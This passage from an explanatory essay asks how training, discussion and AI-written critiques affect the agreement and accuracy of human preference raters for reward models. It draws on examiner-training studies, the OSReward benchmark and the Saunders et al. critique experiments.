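Where training helped, the benefit was clearest in ratings of borderline students. Training may likewise help preference raters most with close pairs, since most raters can already spot a terrible response. But some pairs may be close because the two responses are equally good, and training raters to agree on those would only teach them an arbitrary rule.

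Thampy and colleagues also note that experienced examiners in workplace assessments may respond less to training, especially if the official standard conflicts with their own idea of competence. AI companies that recruit doctors and lawyers as raters could meet the same resistance. This resistance might even be useful if the expert knows something the guide's author doesn't.

None of the trainees in these experiments were choosing between chatbot responses, so the effect sizes are at best a rough guide to how the same training would affect preference labels.

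### Agreement without accuracy

Training can make raters agree more without making them more accurate. *Rater training* tested the parts of frame-of-reference training separately in an experiment. It found that lessons on the standard improved agreement but left raters no more accurate than a carefully designed control group. Practice ratings did improve accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further.

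Suppose experts give a response 4 out of 5, while one rater gives it 3 and another gives it 5. After a lesson, both raters give it 3. They now agree, but each is still one point away from the experts.

Preference labels may have no correct score for raters to approach. Suppose a user asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge. One answer says "about a week", and a longer one adds advice on storing and peeling them. Of two raters, Ana prefers the short answer and Ben prefers the long one because he finds the advice useful. If a reviewer tells Ben that most raters chose the short answer, he may start choosing short answers to stay out of trouble. He and Ana then agree more often, but his labels no longer record what he would want as a user.

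Suppose 60% of raters prefer the short answer and 40% prefer the long one. Two randomly chosen raters agree 52% of the time, and the best-fitting reward gap is 0.41 in favour of the short answer. If half of the minority switch because of the reviewer's message, agreement rises to 68% and the gap to 1.39. The reward model becomes much more confident that users prefer the short answer, even though users' preferences have not changed.

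Now suppose that the long answer also claims that boiled eggs are safe for two days at room temperature, and Ben missed this. US food-safety advice is to refrigerate them within two hours. A reviewer who points out the false claim corrects a mistake and leaves Ben free to go on preferring detailed answers. The comment also keeps his attention on the task, as feedback intervention theory recommends. Telling him only what most raters chose might lead him to change the same label, but he would learn the wrong lesson from it. The difference would show up in his later choices:

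| What the reviewer told Ben | Later pair: both answers correct | Later pair: the short answer contains an error |
|---|---|---|
| "Most raters chose the short one." | Probably short, against his own taste | Probably short, which is wrong |
| "The long one is wrong about room temperature." | Probably long, his real preference | Probably long, which is right |

Both comments make Ben agree with Ana about the eggs, so a company that tracks only agreement would consider them equally effective. The pair with an error in the short answer is a better test, because Ben can't pass it by favouring short answers.

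### Discussion among raters who disagree

The company could ask Ben and Ana to explain their choices to each other instead of telling Ben what the majority chose. If Ana noticed the claim about room temperature and Ben didn't, a short conversation should settle the matter. It should also help if one of them misread the prompt. But if they differ only over how much advice they want in an answer about eggs, they can understand each other and still disagree.

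Some developers use discussion to produce reference labels. For the benchmark in *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three people independently judged whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer or phone. Their verdict stood if all three agreed. Otherwise, two senior reviewers examined the record together and decided by discussion rather than majority vote. Discussion suits questions such as whether the agent saved a file, because the reviewers can look at the same screenshots and find the step that one person missed.

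Other disputes require a rule. For example, an agent might answer a question correctly without looking up or checking the answer, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it completed the task. Sun and colleagues decided to count this as a failure. Discussion can reveal that raters are applying different rules, as some did in DICES, but someone still has to choose which rule to use.

The reviewers deliberated as part of the labeling process, not as an experiment, so the benchmark doesn't show how often a majority vote would have been wrong. The disputed cases do seem to have been hard, since the best of 27 AI judges was right less than 70% of the time on a subset drawn mostly from them.

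Experiments with medical examiners give some reason to doubt that discussion has a lasting effect. In a 1980 study described by Thampy and colleagues, 18 examiners scored videos of students examining patients' legs. Each examiner then received no training, a 30-minute session on the marking criteria, or that session plus two hours of group analysis and discussion. When they scored the same videos two months later, training had not significantly improved agreement. In a 2011 study, examiners and the actors who played patients discussed example videos for 45 minutes just before an exam. The differences between their scores shrank but did not disappear. The actors may have cared more about how a student made them feel, and a short discussion shouldn't be expected to remove that real difference in perspective.

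Groups can also agree because someone gives in, as when a rater outnumbered four to one changes her label to end the meeting. If the company asks each rater to record a label and a reason privately before and after the discussion, it can at least see who changed sides and whether a new fact was the reason. Thampy and colleagues identify a related confusion in examiner training, where organisers often don't specify whether examiners should give the same scores, reason in the same way, or both. For preference data, shared reasoning about facts is probably the safer goal, because raters can accept the same facts and still weigh them differently.

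### Help from AI-written critiques

A rater working alone can get similar help from an AI model that points out possible faults. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this at OpenAI with models that are long obsolete. Raters read a summary of one aspect of a long text, listed every fault they could find and scored the summary from 1 to 7. In half the conditions, they also saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them with a click.

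Raters who were shown critiques found about 50% more faults. They found at least one fault in 78% of the summaries written by a model, up from 54%, and the average score fell from 5.6 to 4.9. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

The lower scores have two possible explanations. The critiques may have helped raters notice real faults, or seeing a list of complaints may have made them harsher about everything. Suppose half of the summaries are flawed and half are sound. These invented scores show that both explanations can produce the same drop in the average:

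| | Flawed summaries | Sound summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| With help, if raters notice more faults | 3.8 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| With help, if raters become harsher | 4.5 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

The gap in ratings between flawed and sound summaries grows from 0.8 to 2.2 points if raters notice more faults, but stays at 0.8 if they only become harsher. The wider gap would help a reward model tell flawed summaries from sound ones.

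Saunders and colleagues checked part of this by asking people to write misleading summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it, each with a standard error of 5 points, which is good evidence that help improved detection. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged the raters' other objections to be valid at about the same rate, 71% with help and 73% without.

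Although the share of invalid objections held steady, their number appears to have risen because raters made more objections overall. Valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the shares above imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Some of the drop in scores could therefore come from faults that weren't there. A stronger test would include summaries known to be sound, particularly because the researchers' model produced a critique even when there was nothing to criticise.

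The experiment doesn't show how such help would affect preference labels. The researchers first tried having raters compare answers but found that task harder to work with. If critiques made raters equally harsh about both responses, the effect would cancel out in a comparison. But most of the model's critiques were about omissions, and a short summary nearly always omits more than a long one. A rater who took all those critiques seriously could choose the long summary even when the user wanted a short one.
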